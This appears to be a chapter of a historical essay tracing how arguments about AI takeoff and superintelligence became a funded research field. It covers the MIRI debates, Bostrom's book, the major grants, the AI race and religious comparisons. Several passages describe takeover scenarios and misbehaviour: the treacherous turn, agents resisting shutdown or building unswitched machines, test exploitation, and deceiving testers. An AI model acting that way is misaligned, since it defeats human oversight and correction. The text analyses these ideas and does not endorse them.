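Karnofsky's third objection was that the institute's scenario was far more specific than it looked, because it was "conjunctive", meaning that several things all had to be true. General AI had to arrive in a sudden jump, before lesser AIs had changed the world beyond recognition, and the distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals had to be a useful one for that kind of machine. He pointed out that programmers often judge how intelligent ordinary software is by how helpful it is, so friendliness might come with intelligence. He thought there was an over 90 per cent chance that the institute's distinction would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

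Muehlhauser replied that the case for the work did not depend on a fast takeoff. He argued that machines would eventually do most tasks, that they would not necessarily do what people liked, and that research could improve the odds. Few people were doing this research and it might take a long time, so he thought it sensible to start early. He added that the change could be sudden even without self-improvement. If computers were already plentiful when someone wrote the first general AI, the number of such AIs could go from one to ten billion as fast as people could copy the software.

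He admitted that it was easy to get the wrong impression. The organisation was called the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky had spent years arguing for a fast takeoff, and its research summary still described the risk in terms of self-improvement. By 2012, the institute's director had reasons for the work that did not depend on the most dramatic part of the story. Those reasons support paying specialists to study AI risk, but they are a much weaker argument for a small team that hopes to build the first superintelligence itself.

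### Doubts about the organisation

Karnofsky's other criticisms concerned the institute itself and did not depend on a theory of AI. He said that it had few impressive endorsements, and that Thiel and Kurzweil, whom its supporters had named to him, seemed from their talks to disagree with its main views. The institute claimed unusual insight into rational thinking but had not tested that insight by pursuing achievements that outsiders could recognise, such as a commercial product. Most of its time seemed to go on blog posts, rationality training and popular writing rather than on AI. In 2009 it had also lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget of $541,080.

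Muehlhauser read a draft and told Karnofsky that his complaints were generally either correct, especially those about the institute's past competence, or wrong but not yet clearly answered in writing. In his longer reply, he conceded that many of the institute's arguments were vague, that it lacked strong endorsements, and that its staff, himself included, had often overestimated their own rationality. He said two former employees had taken the money, the institute had won judgments against both, and it now had better financial controls. He rejected the idea of a commercial product as a distraction.

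He also gave a practical reason for the blogging and conferences. A team to work on Friendly AI would need at least a few million dollars a year and some exceptional mathematicians who cared about the problem, and until very recently the institute had had too little of either. The institute took its aim from the story, but what its staff did each day depended mostly on the shortage of money and people. Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky conceded more to Karnofsky on management than on AI, and neither changed his position on tools or on the value of the research.

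### The strategy conversation of October 2013

The argument continued on 27 October 2013, when Karnofsky and Amodei met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser. Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, also took part. By then the institute was called MIRI and had made technical research its main focus. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) is the transcript of the meeting, and MIRI (2014) published a list of disagreements that all five approved.

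Yudkowsky said that civilisation was not dealing with the problem and that he did not expect this to change, so MIRI would "just go do it". When Steinhardt suggested that he might be wrong about what mattered, Yudkowsky said he could imagine a particular line of research proving irrelevant, but his jaw would drop if someone told him that an intelligence explosion was the wrong thing to worry about. Muehlhauser gave more varied reasons, saying that technical work attracted more able people than strategy did and was better received by academics, and that other groups had taken over much of MIRI's former work.

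Even MIRI's choice of mathematical problems depended a good deal on convenience. MIRI had put much effort into the "Löbian obstacle", a difficulty in getting a machine to prove that it can trust a successor that reasons the same way. Steinhardt had assumed MIRI thought any safe AI would have to overcome it, but Yudkowsky said it might never come up in a real AI. He valued the problem because it was precise enough for other people to work on, which was rare in his field.

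Karnofsky thought the problem was too hard for a small team trained by Yudkowsky. He wanted it to become an academic field, like string theory, with many brilliant people who did not depend on MIRI. Yudkowsky said he would find this more attractive if he could see how everyone might learn to build a friendly AI without somebody first learning to build an unfriendly one. His belief in a fast takeoff was now also a reason for secrecy and for limiting the work to a few people.

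They also returned to the AI that fills the universe with smiley faces. Steinhardt and Amodei doubted that a machine clever enough to make people smile could fail to tell a smile from happiness. Yudkowsky said that it would know the difference, and that the programmers would have misunderstood its goal. A machine can notice and correct a false belief when its predictions fail, but nothing similar alerts it to a bad goal. Language models handle everyday ideas such as happiness fluently, which makes it much less hypothetical that a machine would know the difference. But an agent may not act on what it understands. Agents that exploit a flaw in a test instead of doing the task can often describe accurately what the tester wanted.

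Amodei thought the real disagreement was about transparency, meaning how easily people could see what an AI was doing internally and how hard developers would try to see it. Yudkowsky agreed that if friendly AI proved much easier than he expected, this would be why. He was not hopeful, since researchers looked first for methods that worked and only then for ways to understand them. In the same exchange he said that neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting huge numbers of internal connections, had lost. Steinhardt told him that they were "the hottest thing around". Yudkowsky misjudged neural networks but was right that developers would put working methods ahead of understanding them. Today's agents run on neural networks, and their makers sell them without being able to read most of what happens inside.

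At the end of the conversation, Yudkowsky wanted a design for an agent that pursues a goal and still lets people shut it down. An agent whose goal is to stack red blocks as high as possible would build a shorter stack if it were switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that. Steinhardt first suggested a program that must always stop when it receives a certain signal. Yudkowsky answered that this constrained only the machine the agent ran on, and that a capable agent would build another machine without the switch. Steinhardt came to agree that the hard version of the problem mattered but thought that researchers should solve several simpler problems first. Developers now give agents long tasks, access to computers and instructions to finish, and they must decide how to make those agents stop without waiting for the simpler problems to be solved.

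## How the argument became a funded field, 2014 to 2022

In July 2014, Oxford University Press published *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014), which put arguments MIRI had been making for years into a form that academics would read. Its author, Nick Bostrom, was a philosopher who ran the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group on existential risk. He kept the idea of an intelligence explosion but dropped the word "singularity", which he thought had acquired an "unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura". He gave no date for superintelligence and warned readers that many of his points were probably wrong.

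### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom began with an equation in which the growth rate of a system's intelligence equals the skilled effort applied to improving it, divided by its "recalcitrance", or how hard it is to improve. At first, people supply nearly all of the effort. After a point he called the crossover, the system contributes more than everyone else combined, and each gain in its intelligence adds to the effort behind the next.

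If recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, is constant and the system does all the work of improving itself, its intelligence grows exponentially. Bostrom also worked through a faster case, in which recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. Suppose that human effort alone doubles the system's ability every 18 months. After the crossover, when the system starts to drive most of its own improvement, the next doubling takes 7.5 months and a thousandfold gain takes just under 18. The formula reaches infinity at 18 months, though physical limits would intervene first. But if recalcitrance rose in proportion to intelligence, the same equation would give linear growth and no explosion.

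Bostrom thought recalcitrance, his term for how hard it is to make a system more intelligent, might well be low near the human level. He imagined a machine that understood text as well as a ten-year-old but read fast enough to master the Library of Congress within weeks. He conceded that nobody knew how recalcitrance would change as machines improved, but concluded that a fast or medium takeoff was more likely than a slow one. Language models have since weakened the library example. Their developers trained them on much of the internet long before they matched human experts, so the models had already made most of the easy gain from reading.

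The book's most influential idea was the "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let a project take over the world completely. A project that used this lead to suppress its rivals would form a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making body at the top, which could be a democracy, a tyranny or a single AI. To estimate how large a lead might be, Bostrom looked at six twentieth-century races, including those for the atomic bomb and the first satellite, and found that the second country was between one month and five years behind the first. A takeoff lasting days would probably be over before the runner-up had begun its own, but many projects would advance together if takeoff lasted decades.

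Even a takeoff that lasted a year might produce a single winner. In Bostrom's example, a project needs nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. If its nearest rival is six months behind, the leader finishes three months before the rival gets to the crossover.

In *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, Katja Grace (2014) noted that before the crossover, most of a project's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as quickly. In the same discussion, Paul Christiano, then a graduate student in computer science at Berkeley, calculated that a project with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's armed forces even if it became 1,000 times more productive. He thought others would be more likely to seize such a firm's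 assets than to surrender to it. Another reader cited Cortés and Pizarro, who conquered empires with a few hundred men, and others replied that disease and local allies had contributed much to those conquests. Christiano agreed with Bostrom that a very fast and surprising jump could give one project a decisive advantage, but without such a jump he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

Bostrom combined this advantage with two claims about goals. The orthogonality thesis restates Yudkowsky's conclusion that intelligence does not guarantee humane goals. A superintelligence might care only about calculating the digits of pi. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that such a machine would still have reason to acquire resources and remove threats, because doing so helps with nearly any goal. People could threaten it, and their bodies contain atoms it could use. Bostrom concluded that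 extinction was a plausible default outcome. He also argued that testing might not reveal the danger, because a weak machine with bad goals has good reason to behave well until it is strong enough to act on them. He called this the treacherous turn.

Bostrom also wrote that private individuals have the most influence over an intelligence explosion if governments fail to see it coming. Activists might therefore plan mainly for that case, even if they think governments are more likely to take charge. This is sensible for a small group with little money, but it means the group's plans no longer reflect what its members expect. New recruits who read only the plans could easily mistake them for a forecast.

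### Puerto Rico and Musk's gift

In August 2014, Elon Musk, whom Nick Bostrom had thanked in *Superintelligence*, recommended the book on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The following January, he attended a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, organised by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a new non-profit whose founders included the physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn. According to FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the institute kept journalists out and barred people from sharing a speaker's remarks without permission. *Slides online from The Future of AI* records that all three founders of DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought a year earlier, also attended.

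After the conference, many leading AI researchers signed an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", which even someone who thought an intelligence explosion was nonsense could sign. Musk then gave FLI $10 million for research grants. He explained in the announcement that leading researchers were saying AI safety was important and that he agreed with them (Robohub, *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, 2015). According to CSER (2015), a centre at Cambridge that studies existential risk, most of the money was for technical research and the rest was for fields such as economics, law and policy.

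That summer FLI chose 37 teams to share about $7 million. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that had grown out of GiveWell, contributed $1,186,000. Its review, *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), reports 43 peer-reviewed papers from the programme. Many projects had budgets of around $60,000 a year, less than the cost of one graduate student. Open Philanthropy's staff had also become more worried that some researchers who applied for safety money would just continue their existing work. Still, the programme made it easier for ordinary computer scientists to work on AI safety without seeming odd to their colleagues.

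### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

Holden Karnofsky argued in 2012 that the Singularity Institute's work was more likely to raise the risk of extinction than to lower it. By 2016 he ran Open Philanthropy, which gave away the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. He had made AI risk one of its main causes, and he described the change in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

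Karnofsky had assumed that every important subject has experts. Since few experts supported MIRI, he thought they probably had strong objections that they hadn't bothered to write down. His best guess was that they saw, as he did, that people could build AI as a tool instead of an agent. In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and began to meet people who worked in AI. Their colleagues seemed uninterested in the risks MIRI discussed, or afraid of looking unserious, but did not seem to have a refutation.

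When Karnofsky skimmed *Superintelligence* before it came out, he found its message very similar to MIRI's, only clearer and more careful. He expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it. Instead, Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, agreed that there was a problem in giving machines the right values. Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing, and he saw no AI researcher use his argument about tools. Reports from the Puerto Rico conference convinced him that there were no hidden experts, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the subject than Bostrom and the relevant staff at MIRI.

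He also had technical reasons. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward, made it look easier to build an agent than a tool. Deep learning, which uses large neural networks, made it look very hard to see how a system reached its decisions. In 2012 he had thought both problems unlikely. He had also come to think better of effective altruists and of MIRI's management.

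The lack of a hidden refutation is a good reason to stop dismissing an argument, but it isn't evidence that the argument is correct. Karnofsky tried to find more critics, and reported in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that he and his colleagues had asked for 35 conversations with AI researchers and held 25. Most of the researchers seemed broadly supportive, but few had spent much time on the question, and some prominent people he expected to be very sceptical declined to talk. He also worried about being in an "echo chamber". His closest technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, were friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism.

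### Transformative AI

Karnofsky based his case for funding on the prospect of "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, rather than on an intelligence explosion. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, described several ways this could happen. AI might do all the work of the scientists who invent some world-changing technology, do most of the jobs that people did in 2016 at about the same cost, or transform surveillance or weapons while remaining poor at much else. He put the chance of such AI within 20 years at 10 per cent or more, and said that without this view the cause would probably still be one of Open Philanthropy's areas, but a lower priority.

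Karnofsky's list of dangers began with misuse by dictators, terrorists and others who want power, followed by accidents in which a capable system pursues the wrong goal. He thought a catastrophic accident was not very likely overall, but serious enough to matter a great deal. After the list, he added that rapid and unexpected progress could make the other dangers worse. Most of his reasons would still have applied if he had become certain that takeoff would last thirty years.

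The older story was still influential. Most of the people who had thought about the subject had come to it through that story, which was also the source of several technical problems on Karnofsky's list. His main example of an accident was a machine that takes control of its own reward signal and avoids being shut down, much as in Bostrom's book. But an official who had never heard of an intelligence explosion could accept his reasons for the grants.

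### Where the money went

The main grants fit that broader case. The table gives the largest and those that bear most directly on the story.

| Date | Funder | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Elon Musk | Future of Life Institute | $10 million |
| August 2015 | Open Philanthropy | Future of Life Institute | $1.2 million |
| August 2016 | Open Philanthropy | Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley | about $5.5 million |
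| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $500,000 |
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | $30 million over three years |
| late 2017 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $3.75 million over three years |
| January 2019 | Open Philanthropy | Center for Security and Emerging Technology | $55 million over five years |
| 2020 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $7.7 million over two years |
| 2022 | FTX Future Fund | many groups, all causes | about $160 million by September |

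The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), at Georgetown University, received the largest of these grants to a single organisation. It advises American policymakers on topics such as computer chips, skilled immigration and China's AI industry. MIRI, whose plans depended far more on an intelligence explosion, received less than $15 million from Open Philanthropy between 2016 and 2020. Open Philanthropy made its first grant to MIRI despite strong reservations about the research. It gave much more the next year, partly because one of MIRI's papers had impressed an outside expert.

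OpenAI was a non-profit research laboratory when Open Philanthropy granted it $30 million, mainly to influence how it dealt with safety. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. He disclosed that he shared a house with Amodei and Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. OpenAI's backers had pledged $1 billion, but it later reported receiving only about $130 million in donations altogether, so Open Philanthropy may have supplied more than a fifth.

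In February 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a prominent effective altruist, launched the FTX Future Fund. It planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion, with AI among its main interests. In September it offered prizes of up to $1.5 million to anyone who could substantially change its views on AI. The fund estimated a 15 per cent chance that people would lose control of AI that could do what humans do, with catastrophic results, if such AI arrived by 2070. It asked for arguments about when this AI would arrive and whether people would lose control of it, and entrants did not have to believe in a sudden takeoff.

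The FTX Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Many groups lost money they had been promised, and some had to return grants they had already received. Effective Ventures, the charity behind several effective altruist organisations, later agreed to repay almost $27 million. A court convicted FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud in 2023. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, continued to fund the field.

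### How views on takeoff divided research

Beliefs about takeoff affected what researchers did more than which organisations received money. MIRI's agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014), by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, sets out mathematical questions about any highly capable agent, such as how a machine should reason about a world that contains it, and how it should assign a probability to a mathematical claim it has not had time to prove. In 2016 MIRI published an answer to the second question, a method called logical induction. Its probabilities become more reliable the longer the program runs, but it is far too slow to use.

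Like the institute's earlier theory of goals, this work makes most sense if the first dangerous machine will differ greatly from its predecessors and nobody will get a second attempt. In 2016 MIRI tried to hedge by drawing up a second agenda for systems like those in ordinary machine learning, but two of the researchers behind it left the following year.

In November 2018 Soares, by then MIRI's executive director, announced that the institute would keep most new results private unless it specifically decided to release them. He feared that a better understanding of how minds work would also help people build dangerous ones. He also thought researchers would think more freely if they did not have to ask whether each new idea was safe to share. The policy makes more sense if a few insights separate today's programs from an intelligence explosion than if progress depends mainly on money and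 computing power, because in the second case one published insight matters much less. Two years later MIRI said this line of research had not gone as well as it had hoped. Because so little of it was public, outsiders could not learn from the failure or judge whether the ideas had been dangerous.

Christiano made the opposite case in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Even that would be far faster than recent growth, which has taken about twenty years or more to double the economy. He reasoned that before anyone builds an AI that is superb at improving AI, someone will build one that is mediocre at it. He expected people to pay for the mediocre version, so the world would already be changing quickly when the superb one arrived. Christiano still thought an intelligence explosion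 very likely, but disagreed with Yudkowsky about how it would begin.

If the last safe systems closely resemble the first dangerous ones, researchers can practise on the safe ones. Christiano therefore worked on "prosaic" alignment, which assumes that people might build very capable AI with existing methods. In 2017 he and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot to do a backflip, a goal that is hard to specify precisely. A person watched pairs of short clips and chose the one in each pair that looked more like a backflip. A program learned to predict those choices, and the robot learned to move in ways the program predicted the person would prefer. The training required about 900 choices and less than an hour of the person's time.

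The technique is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and companies use it to make language models follow instructions. Its success is good evidence that research on ordinary systems can produce methods that developers adopt. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because the method depends on a person who can tell good behaviour from bad. Christiano knew this and spent much of his time on ways for AI systems to help people judge work they could not judge alone. Yudkowsky answered that a machine's behaviour might change abruptly even if its abilities grew smoothly, for instance once it became able to deceive its testers. Slow takeoff gives researchers more time and better experiments, but it doesn't rule out such a change.

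The success of deep learning also drew researchers towards machine learning, whatever they thought about takeoff. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt, Christiano and two others, uses a cleaning robot for many of its examples. One problem is how to stop the robot from knocking over a vase to work faster, and another is how to stop it from covering up a mess instead of cleaning it. The paper argues that researchers can study accidents productively without invoking extreme scenarios.

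### Did the warnings start the race?

In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot it had trained with the human-feedback method that Christiano and others had developed for safety research. Google and other companies hurried to release rivals. Some critics saw this as the latest example of people who warned about AI ending up hastening it.

Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to be a longtermist, has made this charge repeatedly. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who used to work on AI ethics at Google, and Torres argue that the race to build general AI grew out of a group of related movements that include rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that the same beliefs produced both the hope that machines will create a utopia and the fear that they will cause human extinction. They also say that people who held these beliefs founded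 or funded the leading companies, and that talk of extinction makes the companies' products seem more powerful and distracts from the harm those products already do.

The founding of DeepMind gives this charge some support. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started the company in 2010 to build general AI, and Hassabis summed up the plan as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. Legg had long thought that such AI might be extremely dangerous. Hassabis and Legg met Peter Thiel, their first major investor, through that year's Singularity Summit, which Yudkowsky's institute ran. Few ordinary investors would then have considered a company with that aim and no product.

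OpenAI's founders were reacting partly to DeepMind. In February 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he recommended Bostrom's book. That May he told Musk by email that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They announced OpenAI in December, with a public statement that it would be important to have a leading laboratory that put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of what people can do.) He said Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind find money and had played a critical part in the decision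 to start OpenAI. Altman was teasing an opponent, but he had direct knowledge of that decision.

Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. They said they wanted a company that put safety first, and that some safety research needs the most capable models, which are very expensive to train. They also argued that if powerful AI was coming anyway, careful developers should be among the leaders. Tallinn led the first investment round, of $124 million. In April 2022 FTX invested $500 million in the company, about three times what FTX's Future Fund had committed to all causes by September. Anthropic had a chatbot that year but did not release it, partly to avoid speeding up the AI race.

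The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic both reasoned that someone would build the technology anyway, so they should build it themselves. Vinge had used the same premise in 1993 to argue that a ban would fail. The premise is partly self-fulfilling, because each well-funded laboratory that acts on it makes it more likely that someone will build the technology.

The usual reply is that commercial pressure would have produced the race even without the warnings. Good evidence supports part of this, since companies had reasons to invest in AI whether or not anyone believed in an intelligence explosion. They wanted better search, translation, advertising and image recognition. Google, Facebook and Baidu had all set up large AI laboratories by 2014. In 2016 Karnofsky quoted a prominent researcher's estimate that industry had probably invested more in AI over the previous five years than governments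 had since the 1950s. In 2017 researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, while working on translation.

Commercial pressure explains why large companies wanted better AI, but it explains less well why some laboratories pursued general AI so early. DeepMind and OpenAI made general AI their explicit goal when most of the industry thought it a distraction. In 2020 a group at OpenAI that included Amodei and several other future founders of Anthropic showed that language models improve predictably with more computing power, data and size, which gave every rival a reason to spend more. Google had built a fluent chatbot, LaMDA, by 2021 but did not release it to the public until after ChatGPT's success.

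Without the warnings, companies would probably still have built capable language models, but somewhat later, and perhaps without three leading laboratories whose founders expected superintelligence. Those laboratories also employed many of the people who worked on safety. How much harm the earlier start did depends partly on takeoff. Christiano's approach needs capable systems to practise on, so starting earlier also allowed earlier experiments. MIRI was trying to finish a theory before anyone built superintelligence, so the earlier start only reduced the time it had.

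## Comparisons with religion and apocalyptic belief, 2008 to 2026

Critics compared the singularity narrative to a religion long before anyone blamed it for the AI race. In both, an immensely powerful being is about to arrive, it will save or destroy the world, and the few people who understand this have to prepare. Scholars use the word millennialism for belief in a coming total transformation of the world, by catastrophe, salvation or both.

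### Heaven, hell and the left behind

One of the most careful comparisons came from a sympathiser, the sociologist James Hughes. He is a transhumanist, meaning he wants people to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, such as ageing. He made the comparison in an Oxford conference talk, *Avoiding Millennialist Cognitive Biases* (Hughes, 2008), and in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008).

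Hughes found millennialism in Buddhist uprisings, medieval peasant revolts and revolutionary socialism as well as in Christianity, and he sorted it by what believers think people can do. Premillennialists expect the world to get worse until a rescuer comes, and most think nobody can change the timing or the outcome. Postmillennialists think people must achieve something specific before the transformation can come. Amillennialists believe it has already begun, for example through a church or a communist state.

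Hughes drew his evidence that some technologists think in similar ways mostly from their own books. Kurzweil expected people to merge with superintelligence, and thought those who adopted the right technologies early would live to see it. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that machines might consume anyone who stayed on Earth too long, to use their matter and energy. Hughes compared this to the Christian story in which the faithful rise to heaven and everyone else stays behind to suffer. He also cited the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who had noticed that most people who predict such an escape into machines expect it within their own lifetimes.

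Hughes warned of four biases: excessive optimism about utopia, excessive pessimism about disaster, the fatalist belief that nothing people do will matter, and the messianic belief that one person, group or project has a unique role in saving everyone. He argued that all four lead people to underrate politics and collective action. He also thought millennialists tend to divide the world into friends and enemies, which can end in violence.

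The Singularity Institute's early plans fit this description well. In 2000 Yudkowsky planned to save humanity with one or two programmers, and to move the project abroad if governments interfered. The later field fits it less well. Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to a centre that advises American policymakers, which it would not have done if it thought politics was pointless.

Hughes did not think millennial fears were always harmful. In the late 1990s many people feared computers that stored years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. Some bought guns and generators, but governments and companies also spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs and new equipment, and many analysts believe this prevented serious failures. He thought fear of bioterrorism had worse effects, because it drew American money and attention away from natural epidemics, which were more likely. Psychological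 research described in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) suggests that people's ideas about how the world will end help to predict whether they want to prevent global threats or ignore them.

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made a more specific comparison in his article *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008). He identified three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief: believers feel alienated in this world, long for a heavenly one, and expect to live there in purified bodies. Geraci found all three in popular books on robotics and AI. His later book, also called *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010), focuses on Moravec and Kurzweil, who hoped people would copy their minds into machines and live for ever. Geraci also interviewed roboticists, AI researchers and devotees of Second Life, an online virtual world.

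This is good evidence about Kurzweil's version of the story but much weaker evidence about AI safety organisations, most of which adopted the version in which a machine has the wrong goals. A researcher can worry about that while being content with an ordinary body, and can work on it without promising anyone a better world, as Christiano and his colleagues did when they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip.

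### Hawking's cat and the Wright brothers

In an October 2016 talk in Zagreb, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski criticised both those who feared superintelligence and those who longed for it. He called the idea "Religion 2.0" because its believers imagine building a God rather than starting with one, which lets even committed atheists enjoy the comforts of faith. In his account, they see the machine as all-powerful, all-knowing, and either kind or a devil. They also consider the matter urgent and need money. He counted four ways in which superintelligence might make people immortal. The talk still has admirers, and Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) introduced it to new readers.

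Cegłowski described two ways to judge a strange claim, using the example of visitors in robes and beads who give faultless arguments that a UFO will arrive in two years. A listener taking the inside view should weigh the arguments, while one taking the outside view should notice that the visitors live in a remote compound and speak in unison. Cegłowski used both views to argue against superintelligence, partly because he knew from experience that he was very easy to persuade.

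MIRI answered all 22 of Cegłowski's objections in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). One was that Stephen Hawking, despite his brilliance, could not talk his cat into its carrier if it did not want to go, and an AI on a server would also have to get its way by talking. MIRI replied that people are much easier to influence than cats, because they respond to money, threats and arguments, and that an AI with an internet connection could hire someone to catch the cat.

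Cegłowski also argued that much of what people call intelligence belongs to whole societies. Intel's best chip designers, he said, would need centuries to make a chip if they were stranded on a desert island. MIRI answered that an AI could copy itself onto every machine in a data centre, pass each new skill to all the copies, and start with everything humanity already knew. This answer deals well with the island's shortage of experts, but a thousand copies of a chip designer would still need factories.

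Cegłowski also scorned the idea that people who cannot build a secure webcam could write down ethics correctly, at the first attempt, for a machine that rewrites itself. MIRI agreed and said this was a good reason not to try. It preferred to design AI that pursued limited tasks and tolerated its designers' mistakes. Cegłowski's objection is strong against Yudkowsky's plans of 2001 and 2004, but MIRI was no longer working on those plans by 2017.

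Cegłowski was right that AI was improving in 2016 because developers trained fairly simple neural networks on huge amounts of data, although the same approach has since produced far more general systems than the ones he described. He also called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", fun to think about but impossible to test with the technology of the time. That comparison is much less apt now that researchers can test whether language models deceive people or resist being switched off, though it still holds for claims about what a superintelligence would do.

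MIRI was most suspicious of the outside view. It argued that plenty of people have wrongly thought they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason would have lost. Medicine and religion both promise to heal the sick, it said, and the only way to tell which of them can is to look at the arguments and the results. Unlike most prophets, MIRI also listed five beliefs and said that giving up any one of them would make Cegłowski's case much more persuasive. One was that AI could improve itself fast enough to double its abilities in a time closer to weeks than to years.

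These are good answers about machines, but Cegłowski was also worried about people. He said that those who expect a superintelligence to take over the world use this to argue that clever people should take it over first. MIRI replied that nobody would decide how much to spend on nuclear security by asking whether they liked the temperament of Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction. MIRI was right about spending, but anyone deciding who should control the bomb would want to know about temperament. OpenAI's founders had reasoned much as Cegłowski described less than a year before his talk.

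### Attention without belief

Wulfsohn wrote that for a time he was convinced that the god scenario, in which an all-powerful machine appears suddenly, would probably happen within a few decades. If asked, though, he would have put its chance much lower than 50 per cent. Alternatives such as a slow takeoff, or a wait of several centuries for human-level AI, felt much less real to him. He paid lip service to them but did not want them to be valid, and he kept returning to the god scenario.

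He gave several reasons for this. He liked science fiction. He kept telling himself that the idea could not be right, and each time he was surprised that he could not rule out any of its main parts. Much of his self-esteem depended on his intelligence, so the thought of a vastly greater intelligence both terrified and thrilled him. A funny video of a dog barking at its own reflection made him think of how helpless people might one day be. He had first read about the subject in a gripping blog post, his profession had accustomed him to unlikely but serious threats, and famous people such as Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking were worried too. He also got great satisfaction from working on whatever he thought was humanity's most important problem. The main thing that held him back was how outlandish the idea sounded, and he hesitated to mention it to people who might think less of his judgement.

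New evidence played little part in his escape. He began to study AI safety as a global public good, something that benefits every country whether or not it pays, which made him think in detail about other scenarios. He suspected he could be more useful in those, and so he wanted them to be more likely. An *Economist* report helped, though he disagreed with most of its arguments against worrying about existential risk. Conversations with Katja Grace and Robin Hanson also helped, during his work for AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop. He also saw that OpenAI's and Musk's goals did not seem to address the god scenario directly, and he had to decide whether they were simply wrong.

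Wulfsohn thought many people in AI safety had probably felt the same pull. He thought it might cause errors throughout the field's decisions and put off the public, along with the politicians whose help the field would need to prevent an arms race. But it also drew people in, and other people's enthusiasm had brought him to the subject. He wrote that he had "no basis to conclude" that the pull had distorted decisions among effective altruists.

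His account is one man's recollection, but it describes an effect that opinion surveys would miss. He could put the god scenario aside when asked for a probability, but it still influenced which ideas came to him and what he felt like doing with his day. In the same way, a whole field could publish sensible forecasts and still spend most of its effort on one scenario. That pattern alone would not prove a bias, since an unlikely scenario may deserve a lot of work if the stakes are high enough. It would be more suspicious if the researchers could not explain why they had neglected other scenarios. Judging how common this is requires evidence about the community itself, including research on how it decides what counts as knowledge.

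### A family tree of beliefs

In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres asked where the story came from. The label in its title, TESCREAL, stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The Extropians were libertarian transhumanists who organised in California from the late 1980s. Singularitarians expect people to create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon, and cosmists want humanity's descendants to spread through space. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR (the research institute Gebru founded), the values behind much of the effort to build general AI go back to Anglo-American eugenics, the movement to improve humanity by controlling who has children. One real connection is Julian Huxley, a prominent eugenicist and biologist whose 1957 essay popularised the word "transhumanism".

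In a podcast interview, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Torres said that profit explains nearly everything most companies do but at most half of what the leading AI companies do, and that without these ideologies people would almost certainly not be talking about general AI. Torres, who had spent ten years in the movement, much of it on AI safety, said that the field of AI safety also came out of the movement. According to Globaia's summary of the paper, not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all the views, and many people who work on AI do not know how close they are to these ideologies.

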